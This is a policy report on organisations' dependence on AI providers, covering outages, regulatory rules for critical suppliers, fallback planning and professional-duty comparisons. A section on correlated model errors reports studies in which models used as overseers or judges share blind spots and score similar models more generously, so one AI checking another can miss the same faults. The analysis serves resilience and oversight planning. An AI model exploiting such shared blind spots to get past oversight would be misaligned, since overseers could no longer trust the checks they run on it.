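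Individuals can move that quickly. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 170 users of AI assistants and found that they used 2.83 platforms on average. Only 17.6 per cent relied on a single platform.

Something like this may have happened on the morning of 4 June 2024, when ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity were all down. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) reports that ChatGPT had already been down for several hours overnight. The only clear sign of overload was a message on Perplexity's site that attributed the problem to a surge in requests. Claude showed a different kind of error, and none of the companies had explained the outages when the article appeared.

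In September 2026, OpenAI attributed its first period of errors to routing. Xinhua gives no cause for the second, which came while Claude and Grok users were looking for an alternative. Overload may have caused it, but nobody has shown that it did.

Automatic switching can make the problem worse. *ContinuityBench* (2026), a study of software that moves requests from one AI provider to another, tested Google's Gemini as the fallback. When 100 conversations switched at once, they used up the fallback's quota, which on a free account might be 15 requests a minute. The software retried each rejected request after exactly two seconds, so the retries arrived together. At that rate, 100 conversations send 3,000 requests a minute, or 200 times that quota, and the fallback stayed unavailable.

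Better software would lengthen the wait after each refusal and vary it at random, so that the requests spread out. This change is easy to make in one company's program, but it helps less when thousands of companies switch at the same time, because total demand may still exceed what the backup can supply. Cloudflare had a smaller version of this problem during its recovery, when a backlog of login attempts and retries overwhelmed its control panel for most of an hour.

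AI services also run short of capacity when no rival has an outage. Capacity overload accounted for 19 per cent of the disruptions with a stated cause in Wu's registry. Ookla counted the days on which complaints about a service exceeded ten times their usual level. Across four AI apps, the total rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, including 39 for Claude. Many of these days fell around surges in demand and the release of new models. A buyer who had chosen Claude as a backup that spring would have been relying on a service that was having trouble keeping up with its own growth.

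Some customers do not switch providers at all. Wu also compared the outages with public records from Ethereum, a blockchain on which anyone can see when a developer releases a new automatic trading program. On the day of an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell to about two thirds of its normal level. Over four days the total was about 15 per cent lower. The records do not show who used which AI service or who switched, but such a large drop is hard to explain if most of these developers had a good substitute ready.

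### When two models make the same mistake

Two models can both be working normally and miss the same fault, which is harder to notice than an outage. A customer who asked for a second opinion is then more confident in a wrong answer.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. On a public leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the average across pairs of models was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another with 71 models and 14,042 questions, it was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent by chance.

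Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87 per cent of the time when both were wrong, although the two have no publicly stated connection.

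The researchers also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen model. Around 20 per cent of applicants received no interview, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the rankings had been independent. Similarly, if 20 different models review a piece of software, a fault that most models overlook might pass all 20 reviews.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity called CAPA. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so CAPA removes the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce:

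CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum. The full version also accounts for how confident each model is in each answer.

Suppose two models must decide whether each of 1,000 log entries is malicious, and each is right about 900 of them. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about 10 entries and they would agree on 82 per cent of the log. If they instead agree on 91 per cent, CAPA is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5, and both are wrong about 55 entries. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, so comparing the models' answers would not reveal those 55 errors. An investigator could still find the first model's other 45 mistakes, but would have to check all 90 entries on which the models disagree, because the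 first model is right about half of them.

Similarity also distorts evaluations in which one model grades another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' written answers to difficult questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Better models both resembled the judges more and deserved higher scores, which explains part of the correlation, but a clear effect remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, rated a small Qwen model 71 per cent correct and a Llama model 67 per cent, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51 per cent to 41.

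Kim and colleagues found a related bias in models used to judge other models' answers. A judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake, so it overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself.

Both studies used models that are now old, and exam questions are very different from forensic logs or hidden sabotage, so their numbers should not be applied directly to the models of late 2026. But Goel and colleagues found that errors became more similar as models became more capable, so there is little reason to expect progress alone to remove the problem.

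A second opinion from another developer's model is therefore useful, though less so than one might expect from the number of suppliers. It works best against faults that affect only one supplier. Three separate bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). A customer who ran the same tasks through another company's model would have had a good chance of noticing the problem.

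To reduce shared blind spots, the buyer should choose the second model for how differently it errs from the first as well as for how strong it is. The buyer can test this by planting known faults in old material and recording which ones each model misses. A somewhat weaker model that catches what the first one misses may be a better second reader than the next-best model on the market, although it will also raise more false alarms.

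### The cost of keeping failures apart

Notebookcheck (2026) advised readers after the September outages that two subscriptions help only if they "stand on different legs". To check this, a buyer has to ask each supplier which clouds, network companies and leased computing centres it relies on, and needs to be told when these change. A defence ministry might get suppliers to agree to this in a contract, but a small company probably could not.

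Money for resilience is often better spent on separating two suppliers than on adding a third. By the earlier calculation, halving the share of failures that affect both suppliers, from 10 to 5 per cent, saves more than four hours of downtime a year, while adding a third supplier on the same shared layer saves about 40 minutes. Buyers can do some of this separation themselves. Krebs on Security's *The Cloudflare Outage May Be a Security Roadmap* (2025) relays advice to use more than one supplier of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and to divide applications so that one supplier's outage does not spread through all of them.

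Separation has drawbacks beyond the extra expense. Anthropic runs Claude on three hardware platforms, which should make it less dependent on any one of them. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's 2025 bugs drew attention to how difficult it is to run a model this way. The same model can behave slightly differently on each platform, so a company that adds platforms may have fewer outages but a higher risk of errors that nobody notices.

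A model that runs on the buyer's own computers does not depend on the shared cloud or network. Notebookcheck recommends one for when a provider cannot be reached, but acknowledges that small local models do not match the large hosted ones. The lower quality may be acceptable for a hospital or town council that needs to keep a few essential tasks going for three hours.

A buyer can guard against overload by paying a backup provider to reserve computing power that other customers cannot take in an emergency. If enough capacity for all the buyer's work costs $10 an hour, reserving it all year costs $87,600. If the main provider is down 1 per cent of the time, the buyer uses the reserve for about 88 hours, at a cost of $1,000 for each hour used. Reserving enough for only the most urgent fifth of the work would cut the annual bill to about $17,500.

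Customers could share a reserve to save money, but this works only if they need it at different times. When a large provider fails, all its customers need the reserve at once. Insurers face the same problem. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80 per cent of AI deployments depend on three model providers, and advises insurers for now to exclude losses caused by the failure of one of these providers. Buyers therefore should not count on an insurance payment after a joint outage.

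Human analysts are the backup that shares the fewest points of failure with an AI service, but they are slow. If each action took a minute to read, a company would need 37 analysts to get through the log of the Hugging Face attack in one eight-hour shift, and very few companies keep that many in reserve. A retainer with a forensic firm costs less, but the firm may have promised the same analysts to other clients, and it may depend on the same models as the AI service.

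People who have worked with an AI tool seem to keep their skill for a while without it. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues on customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months and kept their faster pace when it went down. Support work is much simpler than forensic analysis, and the staff were still doing the job every day. A team that has handed the work over entirely would probably lose its skill, so a buyer that wants a human fallback has to keep giving people some of the real work.

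Another option is to use AI to prepare tools that can run without it. In Wu's study, trading programs already in use worked normally during the AI outages, although the release of new ones slowed. A security team could have a model write its log-sorting scripts and detection rules in advance. These would handle only attacks the team had foreseen, but they would keep working when every AI provider was down.

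Teams can check whether any of this works by running exercises. The simplest is to send a small part of the ordinary workload to the backup every week, and all of it for an hour every few months. This takes staff time, requires the team to maintain a second set of prompts, and will occasionally cause an interruption. But it would probably have exposed the two-second retry fault before a real emergency did.

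The exercise should also include misleading signals. Cloudflare's status page runs on separate infrastructure, but it happened to fail during the November outage too, so some engineers suspected an attack.

One company cannot test what happens when everyone else switches at the same moment. That would take a joint exercise in which many customers move to their backups together, with the backup provider's agreement. Financial regulators, who already have rules for critical suppliers, could arrange one for banks. No comparable authority exists for the companies and public bodies that rely on AI during a cyberattack.

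## Financial rules on suppliers that cannot be replaced

Before a bank in the European Union signs a contract for an important technology service, it must consider whether it could replace the supplier. It must also write and test a plan for leaving that supplier. Britain imposes similar planning duties, and in both places the authorities directly oversee the suppliers whose failure would do the most damage. An institute or ministry that depends on one AI developer could copy much of these rules, although legislators did not write them for AI safety services.

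Most rules on AI have a different purpose. The EU's AI Act, for instance, is mainly about whether a system is safe, fair and transparent. As Shelby argues, a bank could satisfy all such rules and still have no way to keep a service running if its AI provider disappeared.

### What EU law requires of a bank

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It covers information and communication technology, which Shelby notes includes any AI system that supports a financial service. A bank that screens payments with a developer's model must therefore plan for losing that developer, just as it must plan for losing its cloud provider.

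DORA, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires the bank to check before signing a contract whether the deal would tie it to a supplier that is "not easily substitutable", or would add to the important services it already buys from one supplier or from closely connected ones. The bank must also weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, consider what would happen if the supplier went bankrupt, and assess whether a long chain of subcontractors would stop it from monitoring the service. After these checks, the bank may still sign with a supplier it cannot replace.

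For important services, the contract must require the supplier to warn the bank of developments that could seriously affect the service, test its own contingency plans, and allow inspections by the bank and its regulators. The contract must also set a transition period, during which the supplier keeps working while the bank moves to another supplier or brings the work in-house.

The bank's exit plan has to cover the supplier's failure, a decline in its service and the end of the contract. The bank must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or giving its clients a worse service. It has to identify alternatives, plan how to move its data, and test and review the plan periodically. The testing required depends on the bank's size and risks, so one bank might move real work to the alternative while another talks through the move in a meeting.

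Each bank also keeps a register of all its ICT contracts and reports on it to its regulator every year. An authority that collects the registers can see how many banks rely on the same supplier, which a single bank cannot.

### How the EU chooses which suppliers to oversee

The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets use the registers to choose "critical" suppliers, which they oversee directly. DORA gives them four criteria: how much harm a large failure would do, how important the supplier's customers are, how far those customers rely on it for critical work, and how easily they could replace it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 22.2.2024* (2024) turns most of these criteria into numerical tests. A supplier must meet all of the tests before the authorities make a broader judgement.

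| Criterion | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Reach | Supports critical work at 10 per cent or more of the institutions in one category, and those institutions hold at least 10 per cent of the category's assets |
| Importance of customers | Serves at least one global systemically important bank, or a set number of other systemic banks, and also systemic institutions of other kinds |
| Substitutability | For 10 per cent or more of the institutions in one category, either no other supplier has the capacity to provide the service or moving to one would be "highly difficult" |

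In a category of 200 payment companies, the substitutability test would be met if as few as 20 had no alternative supplier. The mention of capacity is useful because a rival with no room for new customers does not count as an alternative, and lists of suppliers usually don't show which rivals are full.

The term "highly difficult" is vaguer. During the consultation, some respondents suggested that a move should count as critical if it took, for example, more than 12 months and cost at least 5 per cent of the institution's IT budget. The Commission included neither figure in the regulation. Under the proposed 12-month threshold, the Pentagon's seven-month replacement of Claude would not have counted as highly difficult. A fixed number of months would have made the test easier to apply but not accounted for how long each customer can wait.

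One of the three authorities then takes the lead for each critical supplier. It examines the supplier's security, recovery plans and incident handling, and how easily customers can move their data and applications elsewhere. A supplier from outside the EU must set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months, or financial institutions will no longer be allowed to use it. Even so, *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited.

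The European Supervisory Authorities published their first list of critical ICT providers on 18 November 2025 (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). It had 19 suppliers, and still had 19 in July 2026, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026). National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* names the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Google Cloud, IBM, the London Stock Exchange Group, Microsoft, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* (2025) also names Deutsche Telekom, Oracle and SAP.

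None of these 11 is mainly a developer of AI models, like Anthropic or OpenAI. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes the whole list as cloud companies, data centres, network providers and suppliers of specialised financial technology, and none of these categories obviously includes such a developer. Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, but they appear to be on the list because many banks use their clouds.

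### The British regime for critical third parties

British regulators require financial firms to map what each important service depends on and to show that they could keep disruption within their impact tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has said it does not intend to write special rules for AI, so a bank that uses a model in an important service has to apply these general ones.

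A separate regime covers the suppliers. According to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* (2026), the Treasury may designate a supplier as a critical third party if it believes a failure could threaten the stability of the British financial system or confidence in it. Unlike the EU's test, this one has no threshold for substitutability, although how easily a supplier can be replaced affects how much harm a failure would do.

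The process usually starts with a regulator's recommendation. The Treasury then writes to the supplier and consults it, and the whole process takes about six months, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*. A leading AI developer may release several new models in that time.

The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA jointly oversee a designated supplier, and can demand information from it and make rules for it. The supplier has to manage the risks to its critical services and communicate openly during major incidents. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) stresses that designation is not the same as authorisation and that financial firms must still do their own contingency planning. A bank therefore cannot treat designation as proof that a supplier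 is safe to rely on.

The regulators' rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but for more than 18 months they applied to no one. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee said that the Treasury must designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). In April the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, complained that the powers were "sitting unused while we remain vulnerable", quoted in Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks*.

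The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026) lists them as units of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

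As in the EU, none of the designated suppliers is a stand-alone AI developer. The Treasury Committee welcomed the July designations but said the government might need to consider specific AI firms as their use in finance grows, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026). A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found that 53 per cent of high-materiality systems, the ones that matter most to firms, already use AI from outside suppliers, according to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026).

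Overseeing the cloud companies probably covers part of the risk, because many customers reach AI models through them. Regulators can press a cloud company to keep its data centres running. They have much less influence over whether a developer changes its model, tightens its filters or withdraws a product, and these were the main problems for customers in the cases from June and July 2026.

The regulators also rehearse failures. On 8 October 2026 British financial firms and authorities completed an exercise that simulated a global disruption to cloud services, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026). The Bank of England now expects firms to act on what they learned. A simulation like this gives participants good practice at making decisions and sharing information, but it does not show whether a backup can handle real work.

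### Shelby's grid

DORA and the British rules require firms to plan but give little guidance on which AI dependencies deserve the most attention. Shelby proposes a grid that sorts them into four tiers by criticality and substitutability. Criticality is how badly losing the AI component would damage an important service. Substitutability uses his three classes of substitutable, degradable and irreducible.

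| Tier | Criticality | Substitutability | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Tell the board, obtain assurances from the provider, plan an exit and work to create an alternative |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Rehearse the fallback regularly and set limits for working without the AI |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Contain the dependency and watch for growing importance |
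| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Ordinary monitoring |

The table doesn't cover dependencies that are degradable but not critical, which would presumably belong in Tier 4. Tier 3 needs watching because people tend to find new uses for a tool that works. A model that an agency adopted to write summaries might be sorting emergency reports a year later, without anyone reconsidering its tier.

Shelby would also extend impact tolerances to wrong answers, because a model that is always available but often wrong never exceeds a limit measured only in hours or days of downtime. He wants firms to decide in advance how inaccurate a model can become before they treat it as failed, and to test it on questions with known answers.

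Shelby's strongest claim is that a fallback a firm has documented but not resourced "is not a control". Many organisations name human oversight as their protection against AI failure. Shelby accepts this only if they have enough people who can still do the work without the AI and who practise often enough to stay able to. Otherwise he calls the fallback fictional and the dependency irreducible, regardless of what the organisation has recorded in its register.

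The claim is persuasive, and experience with technical backups supports it. In November 2025, for example, Cloudflare's older program was ready to take over but read the same faulty file as the new one. The claim may be slightly too strong, because an unpractised team is still better than none, and some will manage. But a buyer cannot know in advance whether a particular team will, so it is reasonable not to count on such a team when setting the tier.

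The grid is a proposal, and nobody appears to have tested it empirically. Shelby illustrates it with three invented examples from banking, but offers no evidence that firms using it recover faster or choose better backups. He acknowledges that its thresholds still need calibration. The grid also depends on honest entries. A manager who wants to save money on staff has a reason to describe a weak fallback as a strong one, and the exercise is the grid's only check on this.

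### A public institute and its vulnerability scanner

Suppose a public institute checks new versions of 40 programs that hospitals and water companies rely on. It uses one developer's model to search for vulnerabilities, and its analysts confirm what the model finds. The hospitals wait for the institute's approval before installing anything, so the model's criticality is high. The institute can tolerate a delay of ten working days, by the end of which it must have reviewed all 40 programs.

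The institute has 15 analysts. Without the model, each needs three working days to review one program well enough. In ten working days they can review 15 × 10 / 3 = 50 programs. The work would slow but stay within the limit, so the dependency is degradable and the institute is in Tier 2.

The model works so well that the ministry then cuts the team to five. Five people can review only 16 programs in ten working days, and would need 24 to review all 40. The institute has no other fallback, so it moves to Tier 1 even though the model, the contract and the developer are the same as before. The move happens when the team falls below 12, the smallest number that can review all 40 programs in ten working days.

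| Fallback | Programs reviewed in ten working days | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| 15 analysts in practice | 50 | 2 |
| 15 analysts out of practice, who need four days per program | 37 | 1 |
| 5 analysts in practice | 16 | 1 |
| 5 analysts with a tested open-weight model, who need one day per program | 50 | 2 |

Losing skill can have the same effect as cutting staff. If the 15 analysts had spent two years only confirming the model's findings, they might need four days per program instead of three, and would miss the limit by three programs. The institute's register would still list the fallback as "manual review by 15 analysts", and only an exercise would reveal the problem.

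The institute might also use the same developer's model to sort incoming reports of attacks. If the sorting failed too, five of the 15 analysts might have to do it by hand, and the other ten could review only 33 programs. The institute cannot manage both failures at once, though each looks manageable by itself. Shelby therefore recommends adding up all the uses of one provider.

An open-weight model on the institute's own computers could return the smaller team to Tier 2 if it let each analyst finish a program in a day. The institute would have to keep testing that model and check that it does not miss the same flaws as the main one. The ministry could then save money on analysts without losing the fallback, but it would have to spend some of the savings on hardware and practice.

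The institute also needs to decide how many wrong answers to tolerate. Suppose it hides 20 known flaws in the code each month, of which the model normally finds 90 per cent, and treats the model as failed if it finds fewer than 16. If the developer changed the model and the detection rate dropped to 70 per cent, this rule would have about a 76 per cent chance of catching the decline in the first month and a 94 per cent chance of catching it within two. An unchanged model would fail by chance in about 4 per cent of months, or roughly once every two years. The institute can run this check without access to the developer's systems, which helps with Shelby's worry that a customer can hardly monitor a model it reaches only over the internet.

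### Applying the rules to safety services

The register and the exit plan would transfer most easily, because a buyer can write both without anyone's permission. A register would have given the Pentagon a list of its uses of Claude, which it apparently lacked when it set its deadline.

An outside evaluator mostly sells its staff's judgement, which is not an ICT service, but finance also has rules for such suppliers. In September 2026 the European Banking Authority published guidelines on services other than ICT. Mondaq's *Beyond Outsourcing* (2026) explains that these also require exit strategies for important functions and aim to stop institutions from becoming "empty shells", which have handed over so much of their work that little remains in-house. The institute with five analysts comes close to that description.

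A compulsory transition period in the contract would oblige a developer to keep supplying a buyer for a while, even if it wanted to leave the market or disliked the customer. It could not have kept Anthropic's newest models running in June 2026, because a contract cannot require a company to disobey a government order. It also gives little protection if the supplier goes bankrupt.

The EU's numerical thresholds would work badly in such a thin market. If ten governments bought classified testing, a single government without an alternative supplier would be 10 per cent of the buyers. Nearly every supplier would meet the substitutability threshold, so it would not help an authority decide which suppliers to watch. Oversight would also be a heavy burden for a small nonprofit evaluator, which might have to take staff off evaluations to answer the overseer's questions.

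More fundamentally, neither regime can create a second supplier. An authority can inspect a critical supplier, make it improve its recovery plans and require its customers to look for alternatives. If there are none, the customers can only record that. A government institute that tests a developer's unreleased model would have no other source to name in its exit plan.

DORA's ban on using foreign suppliers that refuse to set up an EU subsidiary has the same weakness. A bank barred from using one cloud company can usually switch to another. If a government imposed such a ban on the only developer of a model it needs to test, it could no longer test the model, while the developer might lose little.

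In a market with thousands of customers, planning duties could plausibly create demand for alternative suppliers. If every bank had to name an alternative, more companies would have a reason to offer one, and some banks would pay to keep it ready. This is much less likely for safety services because, apart from the developers, a few public bodies do most of the buying, and a new evaluator also needs a developer's invitation. A buyer of safety services would probably have to pay for the second supplier directly.

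A blank entry in an exit plan can still be useful, because the people in charge can see from it that planning alone will not solve the problem. They can then decide whether to pay for a second supplier, keep the skill in-house, seek a legal right of access or depend less on the service. In the institute's case, the minister who approved the cut would at least have known that it removed the only fallback.

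### Governments as buyers

DORA places its duties on "financial entities", such as banks, insurers and trading venues. The British rules bind regulated financial firms and the suppliers that the Treasury designates. A ministry, an armed force or a public AI institute that buys a service for itself is in none of these groups, so neither regime requires it to assess concentration, write an exit plan or test a fallback. Procurement and cybersecurity laws may impose related duties on public bodies, and these differ between countries.

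Governments could adopt most of the duties voluntarily. DORA encourages banks and suppliers to consider standard contract clauses written by public authorities. Governments could write similar clauses for AI safety services, with a notice period, a transition period and a right to test the fallback. A single institute has little bargaining power with a large developer, but several governments that insisted on the same terms would have more.

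Somebody outside the institute would also have to check the plans. A bank knows that its regulator may ask to see its exit plan, but a ministry that adopted the same rules voluntarily would be judging its own work. A national audit office could take the regulator's place. Without warning, it could choose one entry from the institute's register, have the staff switch off the model for a day, and count how many programs they reviewed.

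## Dependence on a firm and dependence on a profession

A lawyer who quits halfway through a case normally has to give notice, allow time to find a successor and hand over the papers. A company lacks these protections when its AI supplier stops service halfway through an attack. The lawyer is a professional provider, a member of a licensed occupation whose duties an outside body can enforce. Professional rules bind the provider, so they protect even a client who planned badly, whereas the financial rules on critical suppliers work largely by making the buyer plan ahead.

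### What lawyers and doctors owe their clients

The American Bar Association (ABA) writes model rules of conduct for lawyers, which are binding only where a state or other jurisdiction adopts a version. Rule 1.16 covers turning down clients and ceasing to represent them. *Proposing Changes to the Comments to D.C. Rule of Professional Conduct 1.16* (2026), by the D.C. Bar Rules of Professional Conduct Review Committee, reprints the current text.

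A lawyer must withdraw if continuing would break the law or the profession's rules, if poor health seriously impairs the work, if the client dismisses the lawyer, or if the client persists in using the lawyer's services for a crime or fraud. A lawyer may withdraw for any reason if doing so causes the client no material harm. Even if it would cause such harm, the lawyer may leave a client who fails to pay after a warning or who insists on something the lawyer finds repugnant.

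Clients therefore have limited protection against losing a lawyer, because the rule mainly governs how the lawyer leaves. In a court case, the lawyer may need the court's permission, and the court can order the lawyer to continue even if there is a good reason to stop. When the work ends, the lawyer must take reasonably practicable steps to protect the client, such as giving notice, allowing time to hire someone else, returning papers and refunding unearned fees.

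Lawyers have much more freedom before they take a case. They can ordinarily decline one for almost any reason, according to Law Week Colorado's *ABA Ethics Committee Issues Guidance on Terminating Client Representations*.

The American Medical Association (AMA) makes the same distinction. *Right to Choose Patients and Duty Not to Neglect* (Lagay, 2001) explains that physicians may choose whom to serve, but should respond as well as they can in an emergency and not neglect a case they have taken on. The AMA's *Terminating a Patient-Physician Relationship* (2022) requires physicians to warn patients at the outset of any foreseeable obstacle to continuing their care. A physician who withdraws must give the patient enough notice to find another physician and, where appropriate, help with the transfer.

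The length of notice depends on what the patient needs, much as a bank's impact tolerance depends on the harm an interruption would cause. A patient in a town with one specialist should get more warning than a patient in a large city. The AMA also says patients have a right to copies of their medical records and to a second opinion.

State authorities can take away a licence, but neither association can. Courts usually decide the wording of the rules for lawyers. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.16 Declining or Terminating Representation* (2025), for example, adds a duty to seek to withdraw in some cases where a client has given false testimony. A client can complain to someone who neither employs the lawyer nor shares in the fees.

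Shared training also makes practitioners partly interchangeable. A second heart surgeon has learned roughly the same methods as the first and can read the first one's notes. But a replacement lawyer may need weeks to learn a complicated file, and a tax lawyer cannot quickly become a good defence lawyer, despite the training the two share.

### How a developer's terms compare

A developer's duties to a customer come mostly from their contract. Brundage and colleagues report that developers and outside evaluators also work under individually negotiated, usually confidential contracts, so one evaluator may have far better terms than another. The comparison below relies on what customers experienced in 2026.

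| Protection | Lawyer or doctor | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Interchangeability | Others have similar training and a licence in the same field | Rival models can need new prompts, software and security approval |
| Enforcement | Licensing authorities and courts | Mainly the customer, under the contract |
| Notice | Reasonable notice, or enough to find a successor | Depends on the contract; Hugging Face had none when filters blocked its requests |
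| Records | The client gets its papers or copies of its medical records | The customer can keep its own data and prompts, but usually not the model |
| Emergencies | Doctors should respond as best they can | No comparable general duty; filters can block a customer even during an attack |

Developers sometimes behave as a professional would. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which is close to what Rule 1.16 requires of a departing lawyer. But the offer was voluntary, so customers cannot count on such help when they plan.

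Professional duties would have helped no more than a contract in the June 2026 suspension, because a lawyer also has to stop when continuing would break the law. The blocked requests at Hugging Face better illustrate the protection customers lack. No one at Anthropic decided to drop the company, but the effect on the task that mattered was the same as if its lawyer had left during a hearing.

Brundage and colleagues report that developers have switched evaluators to weaker models at busy times without telling them, which is harder to notice than a trainee turning up in place of the lawyer a client hired. They also report that developers have updated models during tests, which invalidated the earlier results. Developers often decline to promise not to train on the evaluator's test data, and training on it could spoil the test for later use.

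A patient can get a second opinion without the first doctor's permission, but a researcher who tests a developer's safeguards without an invitation may break its terms of service and lose their account, or fear legal action. Brundage and colleagues want developers and lawmakers to create "safe harbours", which would protect researchers who test in good faith and responsibly disclose what they find. A developer could promise this protection without waiting for a law.

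A well-drafted contract could provide notice, a transition period and the return of data. It could hardly provide outside enforcement, which matters most to customers too small to sue. It also would not make a model as portable as a lawyer's case file. A lawyer can hand over nearly everything a successor needs, but a developer that handed over its model would be giving a rival its main product.

### When refusal becomes a veto

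According to Armstrong in *The US just blacklisted an AI company. Is yours next?*, Defense Secretary Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Anthropic had refused to allow two uses of its model when the company was the Pentagon's only supplier of such a model on classified networks.

The accusation rests on a reasonable argument. When one lawyer among many declines a case, the client loses some time finding another lawyer but still decides whether to go to court. If there is only one lawyer, that lawyer decides whether the case goes ahead. A company that is an elected government's only supplier can likewise set limits on policy, although nobody elected the company. This would be a problem even if the company's judgement were excellent.

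Having more suppliers reduces the risk that all of them refuse a task only if they don't all decide the same way. Suppose each supplier has a 30 per cent chance of refusing a given task. If five suppliers decide independently, the chance that all refuse is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 per cent. If they all follow the same reasoning, the chance is still 30 per cent. The Pentagon had some reason to worry that suppliers would refuse together. OpenAI's chief executive said he shared Anthropic's limits, and Armstrong reports that more than 300 Google employees and 60 OpenAI staff signed letters urging their employers to refuse the Pentagon's terms. But xAI accepted all lawful uses.

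The reply is that a firm may refuse work it considers harmful, whatever its share of the market. Rule 1.16 lets a lawyer withdraw over a course of action the lawyer finds repugnant, even if no other lawyer is available, unless a court orders otherwise. If sole suppliers had no right to refuse, a company would lose that right by outperforming its rivals. A buyer could also create the obligation by neglecting to arrange an alternative. On this view the fault lies with the buyer, and Armstrong advises companies to test in advance what a forced change of provider would cost them.

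The reply is largely right in the Pentagon's case. The Pentagon had the money to prepare a second supplier, and its technology chief later called relying on one model a mistake. Anthropic also declined to extend its service to two new uses but left the existing work running, which is more like turning down a new case than abandoning an old one. Such a veto lasts only until the buyer has a replacement. xAI was available for classified work within days, though moving everything took about seven months.

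The reply fails where the buyer could not have kept an alternative. An evaluator that needs a particular unreleased model can get access only from its developer, however carefully the evaluator plans. By refusing access, the developer can block the evaluation until the model goes on sale, and it can block work on some questions for even longer.

A profession can also deny a service to every client. All lawyers must refuse to help with fraud, so a client who wants that help cannot get it legitimately, and few people object. Courts adopted this public rule and can amend it, whereas an AI developer writes its own usage policy and can change it for commercial reasons. This difference supports having public institutions set the most important limits, and gives weaker support to forbidding companies from setting any.

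Courts can require a lawyer to stay on a case, which suggests a compromise. An independent court or regulator could order a developer to continue an existing service for a fixed transition period, without making it accept new uses. Independence matters because the government compelling the service may also be the customer, as it was when Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act.

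A developer may stop a service because it has found something dangerous in the model, and an order to continue would then prolong the danger. The rule would therefore need a safety exception, like the one lawyers have for illegal conduct. Some developers would probably claim this exception too readily, so the court would need technical advisers to judge whether the danger was real.

### Arthur Andersen and the four firms that remained

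Company auditing is very concentrated, even though it has licences, common standards and duties to the public. The sudden collapse of one of its major suppliers is well documented.

Arthur Andersen was the fourth-largest accounting firm in the United States in 2001. On 7 March 2002 a federal grand jury indicted it for destroying evidence about the collapse of Enron, an energy company it audited. At the time, it audited about 2,400 American public companies. GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), a study by Congress's audit office, traced 1,085 Andersen clients that moved to a new auditor between October 2001 and the end of 2002. Ernst & Young, KPMG, Deloitte & Touche and PricewaterhouseCoopers, known as the Big 4, took 938 of them, or 87 per cent.

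| Client's total assets | Clients that moved | Share that went to the Big 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Over $5 billion | 86 | 99 per cent |
| $1 billion to $5 billion | 185 | 97 per cent |
| $500 million to $1 billion | 116 | 96 per cent |
| $100 million to $500 million | 317 | 92 per cent |
| Under $100 million | 381 | 71 per cent |

In total, 147 clients left for 52 smaller firms. Only one of those clients, the telecommunications company Global Crossing, had more than $5 billion in assets.

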